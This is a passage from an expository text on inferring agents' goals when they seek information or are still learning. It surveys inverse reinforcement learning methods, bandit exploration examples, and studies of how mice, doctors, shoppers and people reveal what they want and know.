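In the firefly study, Kwon and colleagues assumed a record of the agent's actions. In this experiment, Straub and colleagues used only the agent's movements, because researchers usually cannot see the signals that an animal's brain sends to its muscles. Their method keeps a running estimate of what the agent believes. At each time step, it predicts the agent's next position and belief together, scores the position the agent actually reached against that prediction, and uses that position to correct its estimate of the belief. For example, if the agent heads for a point to the left of its target, it probably thinks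 it is further right than it is.

A second test, described in an appendix, gave a less clear result. The researchers drew 100 sets of parameters, with c and σ each between 0.01 and 1, and simulated 50 trajectories for each set. The two methods gave comparable estimates of c, and the baseline's estimates of the target's position were more consistent, but the baseline still failed completely to estimate σ. The clear evidence that leaving out beliefs makes the agent falsely appear to like the light therefore comes from a single parameter setting, in which the agent had no such liking.

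Another of their simulations suggests why c can be hard to estimate. When an agent was already going to the light for information, adding a liking for the light changed its path little. An agent that ignored its own uncertainty when planning went to the light only when c was above 0. Agents that skipped the light also ended up more scattered around the target, which gives an observer another clue to how well they could see.

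### Accuracy on other tasks

Straub and colleagues also compared the two methods on four tasks that involve no light. For each task, they simulated 50 trajectories for each of 100 sets of parameters. They estimated the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the noise in the agent's movements and the noise in its measurements. The figures below are median errors as a fraction of the true value, so 0.11 means a typical estimate was off by 11%.

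| Task | Method with beliefs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole on it | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The gap is large on every task, but these figures combine the agent's costs with its noise levels. In the reaching task, the baseline did particularly badly on noise, which it was not designed to separate by source. The difference in how well the two methods recover the agent's goals is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table. The method that models beliefs also had an advantage it might not have with people, because the simulated agents planned and updated their beliefs with the same techniques it assumes.

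The method approximates every belief with a bell curve, which has a single peak. Many beliefs do not have that shape. The office robot that could not tell the fourth floor from the seventh has a belief with two peaks, and so does the agent in the box game. Straub and colleagues expect the method to give inaccurate results in such cases.

The observer must also supply formulas for how the agent moves, what it can sense and what it might care about, with only a few numbers left to estimate. If there are many numbers to estimate, the search can get stuck on a poor answer, and several answers may fit equally well. The researchers describe their method as a first step towards telling epistemic actions from pragmatic ones.

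### Inferring priorities from the tests a doctor orders

In the light-dark experiment, information costs the agent only the effort of fetching it. A doctor who orders tests before making a diagnosis pays for each one, and how much she is willing to pay is itself part of what an observer may want to know. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, developed a method for cases like this. Active sensing means choosing which observations to make, when to stop and what to decide. Inverse active sensing means working back from those choices to the decision-maker's priorities, which take the form of weights in a loss function:

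```
loss = accuracy weight, if the final decision is wrong
     + deadline weight, if time runs out before a decision
     + Σ (cost weight × cost) over all the tests used
```

The accuracy and deadline weights can vary by disease, and the cost weights by test. The deadline is a chance event, such as a complication, and its probability depends on both the disease and the test. An informative test can therefore still be a bad choice. Jarrett and van der Schaar give the example of a long aptitude test, which gives an employer more information about job candidates but makes more of them drop out.

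After each test result, the best strategy compares the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from running another test. This is a POMDP with one state for each disease and one for the end of the case. The observer has every test result, so it doesn't have to guess what the doctor saw. The method assumes softmax choice and produces a range of plausible weights rather than a single estimate. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling them all and halving the softmax parameter leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

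In one simulated example, a doctor tests patients before surgery for conditions that could cause complications. The accuracy weight is 0.75 for missing such a condition and 0.25 for a false alarm. Once she stops testing, she should report the condition whenever its probability is above 25%, because at 25% the two mistakes have the same expected loss. Her decisions at different levels of certainty are therefore evidence about her weights. The method recovered weights close to the true ones from 300 simulated cases.

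The cost weights affect how often a doctor tests. When Jarrett and van der Schaar lowered all the weights, the best strategy was to double-check each result before moving on to a more specific test. Frequent testing may therefore mean only that the doctor puts little weight on avoiding tests compared with avoiding a wrong diagnosis.

A preference for one test appears as an unusually low cost weight. The researchers simulated 300 cases from a hospital that secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease, and 1,000 cases from other hospitals that had no preference. The estimated cost weights were clearly unequal at the first hospital and about equal at the others. But the method assumes the accuracy of each test is known. If staff at the first hospital were better at carrying out the favoured test, they would have good reason to order it more often, and the observer could mistake this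 for a bias.

The last example uses a doctor who looks only one step ahead. The researchers deliberately analysed her choices as if she had planned optimally. She needed less certainty before diagnosing one of the two diseases, so the analysis gave that disease a higher accuracy weight. Jarrett and van der Schaar say that the weights describe what a decision-maker in effect prioritises, and that real doctors may not be optimising anything. This makes the weights a useful common scale for comparing hospitals, but less reliable for predicting what a doctor would do with more time to plan, because part of a weight may reflect how she plans rather than what she wants.

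### What the observer has to know in advance

| Method | What the observer records | What the observer must already know | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim | The agent's policy, or its actions and observations | The whole POMDP except the reward function | The reward function |
| Ramírez and Geffner | Part of the agent's behaviour | The possible goals, and the whole POMDP except which goal is the true one | The probability of each goal |
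| Kwon and colleagues | States of the world and the agent's actions | How the world really works, and the general form of the agent's model of it | The reward function and the details of the agent's model |
| Jarrett and van der Schaar | Tests, results and final decisions | How common each disease is, how accurate and costly each test is, and the risk of running out of time | The weights in the loss function |
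| Straub and colleagues | The agent's movements | Formulas for its movement, senses, beliefs and costs | The missing numbers in those formulas |

All five methods also assume that the agent knows its own reward function, which rules out an agent that is still learning what it likes.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) accepts that an observer must assume something about how an agent turns its aims into actions. But it argues that the usual assumption in IRL, that the agent sees everything and plans perfectly, is too restrictive for understanding real behaviour, because the reward function then has to account for every quirk of the agent.

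They propose that observers assume part of an agent's description and estimate the rest, choosing which part to assume based on their question. Someone studying doctors might assume what the doctors want and estimate how they revise their beliefs. In the researchers' example, the agent may update its beliefs in a biased way, act inconsistently and have imperfect knowledge of its surroundings.

One requirement in the table is knowing how good the agent's senses are, meaning how probable each observation is in each state of the world. The observer does not need to know this to use the method for rationally inattentive agents in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The method therefore suits human decision-makers, whose attention an observer usually cannot measure.

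A wrong assumption about beliefs can be as harmful as leaving them out. Suppose an observer of the box game models the agent's uncertainty but thinks the agent gives Box B a 10% chance of being full, when the agent actually gives it a 50% chance. The observer calculates that looking through the window first would raise the agent's expected reward from 6 to 6.4. That gain of 0.4 points is less than the agent loses by walking there, but the agent visits the window in 15 of 20 rounds. The observer now puts the odds at about 570 to one that the agent enjoys being at the window, although it goes there only for the information. With the right starting belief, the same 20 rounds favoured the true goal.

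The observer can't detect the mistake from the box the agent chooses when it skips the window. In those rounds the agent takes A, which is the right choice whether it thinks B has a 10% or a 50% chance of being full. The observer would have to offer it a different choice. If A held 4 points instead of 6, an agent that skipped the window would take B if it thought B had a 50% chance of being full, and A if it thought the chance was 10%.

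*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much errors in a learned POMDP can distort the estimated reward function. Its data are pairs of recorded behaviours, each labelled to show which of the two is preferred. The method learns a POMDP, uses it to reconstruct the beliefs behind each recording, and then finds the reward function that best explains the labels. If the POMDP is wrong about how the world changes or what the agent can sense, the reconstructed beliefs will be wrong too. The limit applies to rewards learned from preference labels, so it offers no guarantee to an observer who has only the agent's actions.

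## What if the agent is still learning what it likes?

Someone who has just joined a film service may not know which films she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who explores several genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. Until then she chooses many films just to try them, and a program that treats them all as favourites will recommend the wrong films. She knows which film she is choosing but not how much she will enjoy it, so her uncertainty differs from that of a robot that doesn't know which floor it is on.

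### Choosing the option that looks worse

The usual model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent faces several options, called arms, and can learn each one's average payout only by trying it. Each time it tries an unfamiliar arm, it gives up a chance to use the best arm it has found so far. *Mating with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the model to the search for a partner. Each possible partner is an arm, and time spent with one gives a noisy impression of compatibility.

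One well-known way to handle this trade-off is the upper-confidence rule. The agent gives every option a score and picks the highest:

```
score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)
```

Here t is the total number of choices the agent has made, and n is the number of times it has chosen this option. The second term is a bonus for options the agent knows little about. It shrinks as the agent tries the option and grows slowly while the agent chooses others.

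Suppose an agent has tried option A ten times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B twice, with an average of 0.5. The bonus is 0.70 for A and 1.58 for B, so the agent picks B, the option it currently rates lower. If both averages stay where they are, it picks B six times in a row:

| Choice | Earlier tries of B | Score of A | Score of B | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 2 | 1.30 | 2.08 | B |
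| 14th | 3 | 1.32 | 1.81 | B |
| 15th | 4 | 1.33 | 1.65 | B |
| 16th | 5 | 1.34 | 1.54 | B |
| 17th | 6 | 1.34 | 1.46 | B |
| 18th | 7 | 1.35 | 1.40 | B |
| 19th | 8 | 1.36 | 1.35 | A |

Now suppose an observer starts watching at the 13th choice and assumes that the agent knows what it likes and chooses by softmax. The observer wants to know whether the agent prefers A by 0.1 or B by 0.1. With the softmax parameter α at 10, each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.7, and six such choices multiply the odds by about 400.

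Watching for longer would correct this observer's mistake about which option the agent prefers, but slowly. With the averages still at 0.6 and 0.5, B would get about 39 of the first 100 choices and about 250 of the first 1,000.

When an agent chooses an option because it knows less about that option, psychologists call this directed exploration. In random exploration, such as softmax choice, variability in the agent's choices leads it to try options regardless of what they would reveal. According to *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020), early research suggested that people explore randomly, but later studies found that they also use their uncertainty to guide their choices. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (2021) found that people combine these demanding strategies with simpler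 rules of thumb. An observer who models people with softmax alone will therefore mistake some of their directed exploration for liking.

### What a switch gives away

An observer who knows the agent's rule can use the same choices to estimate how much higher the agent rates A than B. At the 18th choice the agent still picked B, so B's score was at least as high as A's. B's bonus was 0.15 larger than A's, so the agent rated A at most 0.15 above B. At the 19th choice it went back to A, when B's bonus was only 0.09 larger, so it rated A at least 0.09 above B. The observer can therefore place the difference between 0.09 and 0.15 without seeing any rewards, and the true difference is 0.1.

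In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) turned this reasoning into a general method. They point out that when Stuart Russell proposed IRL in 1998, he already asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". An observer can infer how bad the worse options are from how long a learner takes to give each of them up, but can't infer this from an expert who always picks the best option.

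Their method estimates the difference in value between an option and the agent's eventual favourite. It uses the difference between the two options' bonuses the last time the agent switched from that option to the favourite. They also cover an agent that tries all its options in rotation and drops each one when it is clearly worse than the best. For that agent, the estimated difference is twice the margin of uncertainty when the option is dropped.

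Guo and colleagues proved that no method can make an observer's error in estimating an option's reward shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent tried the option. Their own estimates come close to this limit, and are about as accurate as those of someone who could see all the rewards and average them.

As a result, the observer could more easily infer the preferences of agents that explored more. Exploring more also gave these agents higher regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. In simulations with four options, the values of the worst options were the hardest to estimate because the agent soon stopped trying them.

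The researchers also tested the method on battery charging, using lifetimes modelled on real experiments. An upper-confidence program searched among 20 charging procedures for the one that made batteries last longest. The observer saw only the order in which the program tested them, and its estimates of the battery lifetimes improved as the search went on. An engineer could use such estimates to judge the rejected procedures without running the tests again.

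All this depends on the observer knowing how the agent explores. Some agents use the reasonable strategy of trying options at random for a fixed period and then committing to whichever did best. Their early choices reveal nothing about the rewards, because they don't depend on them. Guo and colleagues also considered an observer who knows only that the agent learns efficiently, and who estimates rewards from how often the agent chose each option. That observer's error never shrinks to zero, however long the record. An observer who knows the rule but not the size of the bonus can still tell that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another. People also vary their choices at random, a case the researchers left for later work.

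Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions about the learner, at first assuming only that its average regret per choice falls towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is whatever the learner chose last, but is not guaranteed to learn anything more. To prove this limit, they considered a learner that always picks the first option. It has no regret whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good, so the observer cannot tell from its choices which is true. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who assumed that the learner follows a particular rule, not just that it gets good results.

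The second learner that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied makes softmax choices using estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. It still chooses inferior options occasionally, and the worst ones least often, so an observer who knows its softmax parameter can infer the rewards from how often it chooses each option. If the learner improves fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. But this learner explores at random and never picks an option to gain information. The researchers note that softmax describes imperfect choice and is not a model of exploration.

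### Watching a learner improve

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit, today's choice affects which options are available tomorrow, so an observer has to infer what the learner wants from changes in its whole way of acting. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Bob, a French visitor who watches his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob can't ask about the rules, but he sees Alice make mistakes and correct them, which also shows him what to avoid.

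Their method assumes that the learner improves in a particular way:

```
P_new(a | s) ∝ exp( Q_old(s, a) / τ )
```

Here Q_old(s, a) is the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s and then following the old policy, and τ sets how random the new policy is. Suppose a learner used to turn left and right equally often, and after one improvement turns left 73% of the time. If τ is 1, turning left must have been worth one point more to the learner than turning right, including later rewards. To find the reward for the turn itself, the observer needs to know the old policy, so that it can calculate the value of what would have come next and subtract it.

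Jacq and colleagues proved that two successive policies of a learning agent are enough to recover its reward function, apart from additions that leave the best policy unchanged. The observer must know both policies exactly and know how the world responds to actions. In a small grid world, a learner scored −19.7 when it moved at random and 0.7 after one improvement to its policy. An observer who saw both policies recovered a reward function whose best policy scored 5.7, the highest score possible.

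They then gave the observer only samples of behaviour from four types of learner. The observer's policy scored higher than the learner's best policy for three types. It scored slightly lower for the fourth, which used Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value.

On three of four simulated robot tasks, an agent trained on the inferred reward function improved on the learner by 40% to 54%, measured against the learner's progress during observation. The learners had not finished learning, so there was room to improve on them. The scores also measure how useful the inferred reward function was for the same task, which is a looser test than checking whether it matched the learner's goal.

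The fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, ended up worse than when the learner began. Jacq and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the learner often fell over early in training and stayed down, which made lying on the ground look rewarding. If they are right, the observer mistook the learner's early failures for a goal, even though the method was designed for agents that are still learning.

Directed exploration also conflicts with the assumption that the agent steadily improves. When the bandit agent switched from A to B for six choices, its expected reward fell.

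Other versions assume that the learner improves by small steps in whichever direction raises its reward fastest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer can see the internal settings of the learner's policy at each stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's movements and actions, but it assumes the observer knows the size of each step. That assumption is reasonable for a program whose training code is available, but much less so for an animal or a person.

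### Changing priorities in liver transplants

The methods described so far aim to recover what the learner will eventually want. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) also estimates what the learner believed about its rewards along the way. In a contextual bandit, each option comes with a description. For example, when a donated liver becomes available, doctors choose among waiting patients who differ in age, blood test results and other features. The doctors learn from experience how much each feature should count.

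An agent's beliefs about rewards are harder to estimate than its beliefs about where it is. Beliefs about location depend on observations that may be on record, while beliefs about rewards depend on how satisfied the agent was with each result, which nobody records. The method therefore guesses the missing rewards. It assumes that the agent draws a set of weights at random from its current beliefs, makes a softmax choice using those weights, and updates its beliefs based on the result. The agent's choices vary widely while it is unsure and become more consistent as it learns. The method alternates between filling in plausible rewards and improving its estimates of the true weights and the agent's starting belief.

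The researchers tested it using simulated decision-makers and real descriptions of patients and livers. The table shows the total error in the estimated weights. Giving every feature equal weight would produce an error of 0.477.

| Simulated decision-maker | Standard IRL | Method that models learning |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights from the start | 0.252 | 0.121 |
| Samples from its beliefs | 0.224 | 0.149 |
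| Uses an upper-confidence rule | 0.258 | 0.148 |
| Takes whatever looks best so far | 0.266 | 0.141 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Learns at a steady rate | 0.266 | 0.225 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.251 | 0.246 |

The method that models learning did better in every row, even for upper-confidence agents, which follow a different rule from the one it assumes. But it also did better when the agent had nothing to learn and standard IRL's assumption was correct, so part of its advantage must come from something other than modeling learning. Each figure averages only five runs, and the results for standard IRL varied widely in the first four rows.

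Hüyük and colleagues applied a more flexible version, which assumes only that beliefs change smoothly, to real transplant decisions from a patient register covering 1995 to 2020. They found that creatinine and INR, two blood measurements that had counted for little in 2000, became much more important during the following decade. Their importance then fell for a while and rose again from 2015. The program used no information about transplant policy, yet these changes match the policy's history. In 2002 the United States introduced a severity score that relies heavily on both measurements. Exceptions to the score later became more common, and in 2015 a new rule limited them.

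The match suggests that the method can detect real changes in how doctors decide. It is weaker evidence that the doctors were learning, since they may have been following new rules. The flexible version doesn't estimate a true reward function either, so it can't separate a change in what doctors believed from a change in what they wanted. Like Jarrett and van der Schaar, Hüyük and colleagues don't claim to identify anyone's real intentions.

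### Shoppers who try a brand to find out

Economists were modelling learners of this kind well before most of the work on IRL. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, studied shoppers who don't know how good each brand is. A shopper gets a noisy signal of a product's quality each time she uses it or sees an advertisement for it, and she updates her expectations after each signal. In one of their two models she buys the brand she expects to satisfy her most now, while in the other she also considers future purchases, which gives her a reason to buy a brand as an experiment.

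Suppose the two brands are worth the same as the boxes in the box game, 6 points for A and either 10 or 0 for B with equal chance, except that B's value never changes and a shopper learns it by buying B once. A shopper who thinks only of today buys A, and so does one who looks ahead but will never buy the product again. If she will buy twice, choosing A both times gives 12 points, while trying B first averages 13, with 5 from the trial and 8 from the informed choice that follows. She should therefore try B first, and the advantage of doing so grows with each further purchase she expects to make.

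If a shopper buys brand B once and brand A from then on, an observer who assumes she has fixed tastes and full knowledge has no good explanation. She might have wanted a change, or she might have been learning what she likes. Both motives make people switch brands, but they lead to different behavior later. A shopper who is trying brands to learn about them stops once she knows them, and has less reason to start if an advertisement has already told her enough. One who likes variety keeps switching among brands she knows well, and may switch even on her last purchase. Psychologists use the same contrast in the Horizon task, a laboratory game that varies how many choices a player has left.

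To see trial purchases fade, a researcher needs records from when the shopper knew little. Heilman, in *Brand choice dynamics of consumers over their life-time of purchasing*, modelled people's choices from their first ever purchase of a type of product to their last, with separate preferences for each stage. She theorizes that choices change as buyers gain expertise and see less risk in a purchase, but also as their needs and the market change, so a fall in brand switching may not come from learning.

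### When fading exploration looks like a fading goal

An observer can also explain changing behaviour by letting the reward function itself change. Animals do get tired, full or thirsty. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, represent an animal's reward as a blend of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place a value:

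```
reward of place s at time t = Σₖ (weight of map k at time t) × (value of s on map k)
```

The weights drift slowly. On a simulated grid where the agent's interest shifted from water to home, the method recovered both the maps and the changing weights. Because the rewards did drift in that simulation, the test does not show what the method would infer from a learner whose goal stayed the same.

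The bandit agent rates A above B by 0.1 throughout. Suppose an observer again assumes softmax choice with α at 10, but allows the reward to change over time. The agent picks B in 39 of the first 100 choices, from which the observer infers that it prefers A by about 0.05. In choices 901 to 1,000, it picks B only about 18 times, and the inferred preference triples to 0.15. The observer would report that the agent gradually lost interest in B, although only the agent's uncertainty had changed.

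Ashwood and colleagues applied their method to two groups of ten mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. One group was thirsty and could find water in the maze, and for these mice the researchers found a water map and a home map. For the other group, which had no water in the maze, they found an "explore" map. The method assumes the mouse knows the maze's layout with certainty. A mouse that entered a passage to see where it led would therefore appear to value being in the passage, and to value it less once it had learned the way.

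However, the mice may have been doing more than learning. Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment and reported in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* that mice mastered the route to the water after about ten successes. The mice spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring, and they kept exploring long after they had mastered the route, even when there was no reward to find. A search for water should have ended sooner, so these mice may have been curious or had some other reason to keep moving.

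Later methods let the reward function change in more ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) models an animal that switches between goals such as finding water, resting and exploring, and whose rewards and choices depend on where it has recently been. This captures some of the effect of memory, but still treats exploring as a goal. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred how the internal rewards of mice changed while they learned a maze with cues. Their models predicted actions they had not been fitted to, but a model in which the mice's knowledge changed while their goal stayed the same might predict those actions too.

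This flexibility makes it harder to be sure of any one answer. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can vary over time, the usual ambiguity about which reward function is right can arise again at every step. The paper therefore looks for the reward function that changes least often, which is a sensible preference but not evidence that the agent's goals were stable.

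*Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* (2025) takes the opposite approach with 31 mice learning a visual task. The researchers recorded every reward, assumed the mice were trying to get more of them, and estimated the rule by which their choices improved. In their model, the goal stays fixed and all changes in behavior come from learning and noise. It suits a task in which the experimenter controls the reward, but not a maze where a mouse may have its own goals.

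Offering the agent an unfamiliar option could help distinguish learning from a change of goal. Under the upper-confidence rule, an option the agent has never tried has an unlimited bonus, so the agent would try it at once, no matter how rarely it had been exploring. An agent that had lost interest in exploring would not have this reason to try it.

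## Can people tell learning from wanting?

People routinely infer each other's reasons for acting without working through a formal model such as a POMDP. In *Intuiting Informavores*, a doctoral thesis on how infants understand information-seeking, Varga (2024) explains why this ought to be hard. Almost every action gives the agent some new information, so an observer has to decide whether the information was the purpose or a by-product. Someone may pick up a bottle to drink from it or to feel whether it is cold. It can also be unclear what a person is trying to learn. Someone who peers at a thermometer probably wants to know the temperature, but might be looking for fingerprints.

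To help tell learning from wanting, observers can consider the situation, including what the agent can see and how much effort a search takes, and watch how the agent moves.

### Walking round a building to look

The best-known study of this question is *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). It used short animations of a hungry student on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In the main example, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, pauses, and goes back to the Korean truck.

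Sixteen people watched this and many similar scenes. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the far spot. In the main example, they judged that he liked Mexican food best and Korean second, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck was not on campus, so an observer who inferred his tastes only from where he went could not have concluded that he liked it best.

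Baker and colleagues built a model of these judgements that infers the student's tastes and starting beliefs together, much as the machine methods do. They assumed that he sees everything in his line of sight, that each step carries a small penalty, and that he makes softmax choices. But they built the model to reproduce what people conclude about the student, whether or not those conclusions are right.

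The researchers compared it with three simpler models. In one, the student already knows where every truck is. In another, walking takes him no effort. The third leaves out his mental states and predicts people's ratings from how far he moves towards each truck.

In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out what the student had seen. They knew how he ranked three food carts, but not where the carts stood or whether his top two were open. In one scene, the student passes a cart to the north, looks west, and comes back to eat at the north cart. People concluded that his second choice was in the north and that his favourite was in the west but closed. If he had found his least favourite in the west, he would have gone on to check the east.

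The table shows how closely each model's predictions followed people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | What the student likes | What he first believed | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
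| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row represents the observer from the box game who leaves out the value of information. People in this study did not reason like that observer. The movement model matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but its weights had been fitted to those ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters.

The figure of 0.91 for tastes is less impressive than it looks, because the scenes fell into seven basic types and people's ratings of the student's tastes hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers allowed for type, the model's finer predictions had no detectable relationship with those ratings. The model did predict the differences between types correctly. For example, when the far spot turned out to be empty, neither people nor the model could infer whether the student had been hoping for Mexican or Lebanese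 food.

The study also doesn't measure whether people judge others correctly. The student was a triangle on a screen with no real tastes, so ratings of those tastes could not be right or wrong. The researchers also told participants what the student could and could not see, and the display marked his field of view at every step. Participants therefore knew that he was unaware of what was at the far spot, and they knew exactly when he found out. An observer in the street or at a hospital has to guess what a person knows and when they learned it.

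Participants also did not have to say whether the student was going somewhere or finding something out. Baker and colleagues note that people might describe the same walk as a trip to the Mexican truck or as a trip to see which truck was there. In their model, the student has no separate desire for information and looks around only because it helps him eat well. If the wall had a window that he could see through but not walk through, the model would sometimes predict that he would go to the window first.

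### What people infer from the price of a search

Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, asked what a search reveals about the searcher's knowledge. Forty adults saw whether an explorer chose to fetch a map before hunting for treasure on an island. They judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much the explorer expected the map to reveal.

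Whether the explorer takes the map does not settle either question. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger point out that ignorant people pass up information that takes too much effort to get, and that knowledgeable people often confirm what they know when it is convenient. Participants seemed to allow for this, as their judgements correlated at 0.86 with a model in which the explorer weighs what the map offers against the effort of getting it.

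In the box game, the number of points an agent gives up to look can matter a lot. Suppose an observer knows that the agent cares only about the boxes, but doesn't know whether the agent already knows what Box B holds. The softmax parameter is again 1, and looking is worth 2 points to an agent that doesn't know what the box holds.

| Cost of the walk to the window | If the agent goes | If the agent doesn't go |
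|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Odds that it is ignorant × 2.2 | Odds that it already knows × 3.4 |
| 4 points | Odds that it is ignorant × 6.6 | Odds that it already knows × 1.1 |

An agent that turns down information that is easy to get probably has it already, but if the information is hard to get, the agent may not know it. Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger report in *The price of knowledge* that four- and five-year-olds also use the difficulty of exploring to infer what others know and want to know.

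Some of these expectations may be present even earlier. Varga proposes that observers expect people to look for information that helps with what they are doing, to explore what is new to them, and to get the most information for their effort. He tested this by measuring how long infants looked, since they tend to look longer at what they don't expect. Fourteen-month-olds looked longer when an agent who already knew where an object was went to check than when an uncertain agent did. In other experiments, infants expected agents to explore a new object rather than a familiar one, and looked longer when an agent passed up the more informative of two actions that took equal effort.

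The first result is close to what an observer needs for goal inference, because it concerns whether the agent had anything to find out. However, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* measured where people look just before an agent acts, and its results were less clear. The eye movements of 703 adults differed between knowledgeable and ignorant agents. Those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted. Toddlers may not make the distinction, or the task may have been a poor way to reveal it.

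### Shaking a box

An observer may not know what the agent can see or how much time or effort a search takes. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, tested what people can infer from movement alone. They filmed 16 volunteers shaking a closed box to find out, in one round, whether it held 5 or 15 coins and, in the other, whether the object inside was a ball or a cube. All 16 got both answers right.

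Another 100 people then watched pairs of videos, without sound or visible faces. Each pair showed the same volunteer in both rounds, and the observers had to say which video came from which round. They were right 76.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only four of the 100 scored below 50%.

Observers might have told the two tasks apart by how the contents moved the box, since a pile of coins moves differently from a single solid object. Croom and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the box held the same 20 small cubes in both rounds. The volunteers didn't know this and thought they were either counting the objects or identifying their shape. New observers still identified the task correctly 63.7% of the time.

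Observers also scored lower, at 65.9%, in an experiment where the contents still differed between rounds but the volunteers' task was harder. Most of the drop had therefore happened before the researchers made the contents the same, so it doesn't mean that the contents explained much of the first result. Only four of 18 volunteers answered both rounds of the harder game correctly, yet observers could tell the rounds apart even for volunteers who got both wrong, so people can sometimes recognize what a searcher was trying to learn even when the search fails.

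The volunteers often shook the box up and down to count and tilted it from side to side to judge shape. Observers needed little coaching to use such differences, since another group given only two sentences of instructions scored 63.7%, the same as before. Still, these observers had only two answers to choose from and were wrong more than a third of the time, even though the people they watched were making no effort to hide anything.

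Varga objects that these results don't explain how observers recognise a search for information, because the observers already knew they were watching one. The last experiment partly answers this. Before mentioning any guessing game, the researchers asked observers why the people were shaking the boxes, and 75% said it was to find something out. But shaking a closed box is a familiar way to find out what is inside, and few other explanations come to mind.

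### Learning or doing

A harder test is to show people shaking a box for some other reason. Croom, Zhou and Firestone described such a test in a conference presentation, *Learning or doing?* (2024), and more fully in *Learning looks different from doing* (2025). They made 216 videos of volunteers who each had one of six tasks. The three learning tasks were to find out the number, shape or size of the objects in the box, and the three doing tasks were to shuffle the objects, make them collide or make them jump into the air.

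Observers in the first experiment knew which tasks they might see, while those in the second knew only that some videos showed learning and others showed doing. Both groups could tell learning from doing by the shaking alone. The published abstracts give no percentages, so it is unclear how much an observer could rely on the difference.

In the third experiment, observers had to name the task in each video. They tended to confuse one learning task with another, or one doing task with another, more often than they confused learning with doing. This suggests that people recognise a search for information as a type of action and don't just memorise what counting or shuffling looks like. Observers made the same distinction in the fourth experiment, when they answered in their own words.

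This is the most direct evidence that people can avoid mistaking learning for something else, but "doing" in these videos is narrower than wanting. A volunteer has to move the box differently to mix the objects than to count them. Outside the videos, the same action often serves either purpose. A woman who enters a shop to buy bread and one who enters to ask a price both walk through the door, and a film subscriber presses the same button to watch an old favourite as to try something new. No volunteer shook the box just because they liked shaking it, which would have been closer to the agent that enjoys the window.

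Even when the movements might differ, people do not always notice. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) showed 30 adults natural scenes of someone grasping an object either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else, and found only weak evidence that the adults could tell which action would follow.

An observer who misses the purpose of an action may invent one. *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions* (2013) found that when a movement is clearly intentional but doesn't efficiently achieve anything outside the agent, adults conclude that the movement itself is the goal. This is correct for a dancer, but if someone is searching and the observer doesn't realise it, the same reasoning leads to the error the baseline method made in the light-dark experiment, where it interpreted a detour to gather information as a preference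 for one side of the room.

### Why some searches are harder to recognise

Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, used recordings of adults playing with four simulated balls on a touchscreen. Each player was trying to find out either which of two balls was heavier or whether the two attracted or repelled each other. A group of 110 observers watched 16 clips of 45 seconds each and said whether the player was testing mass or force.

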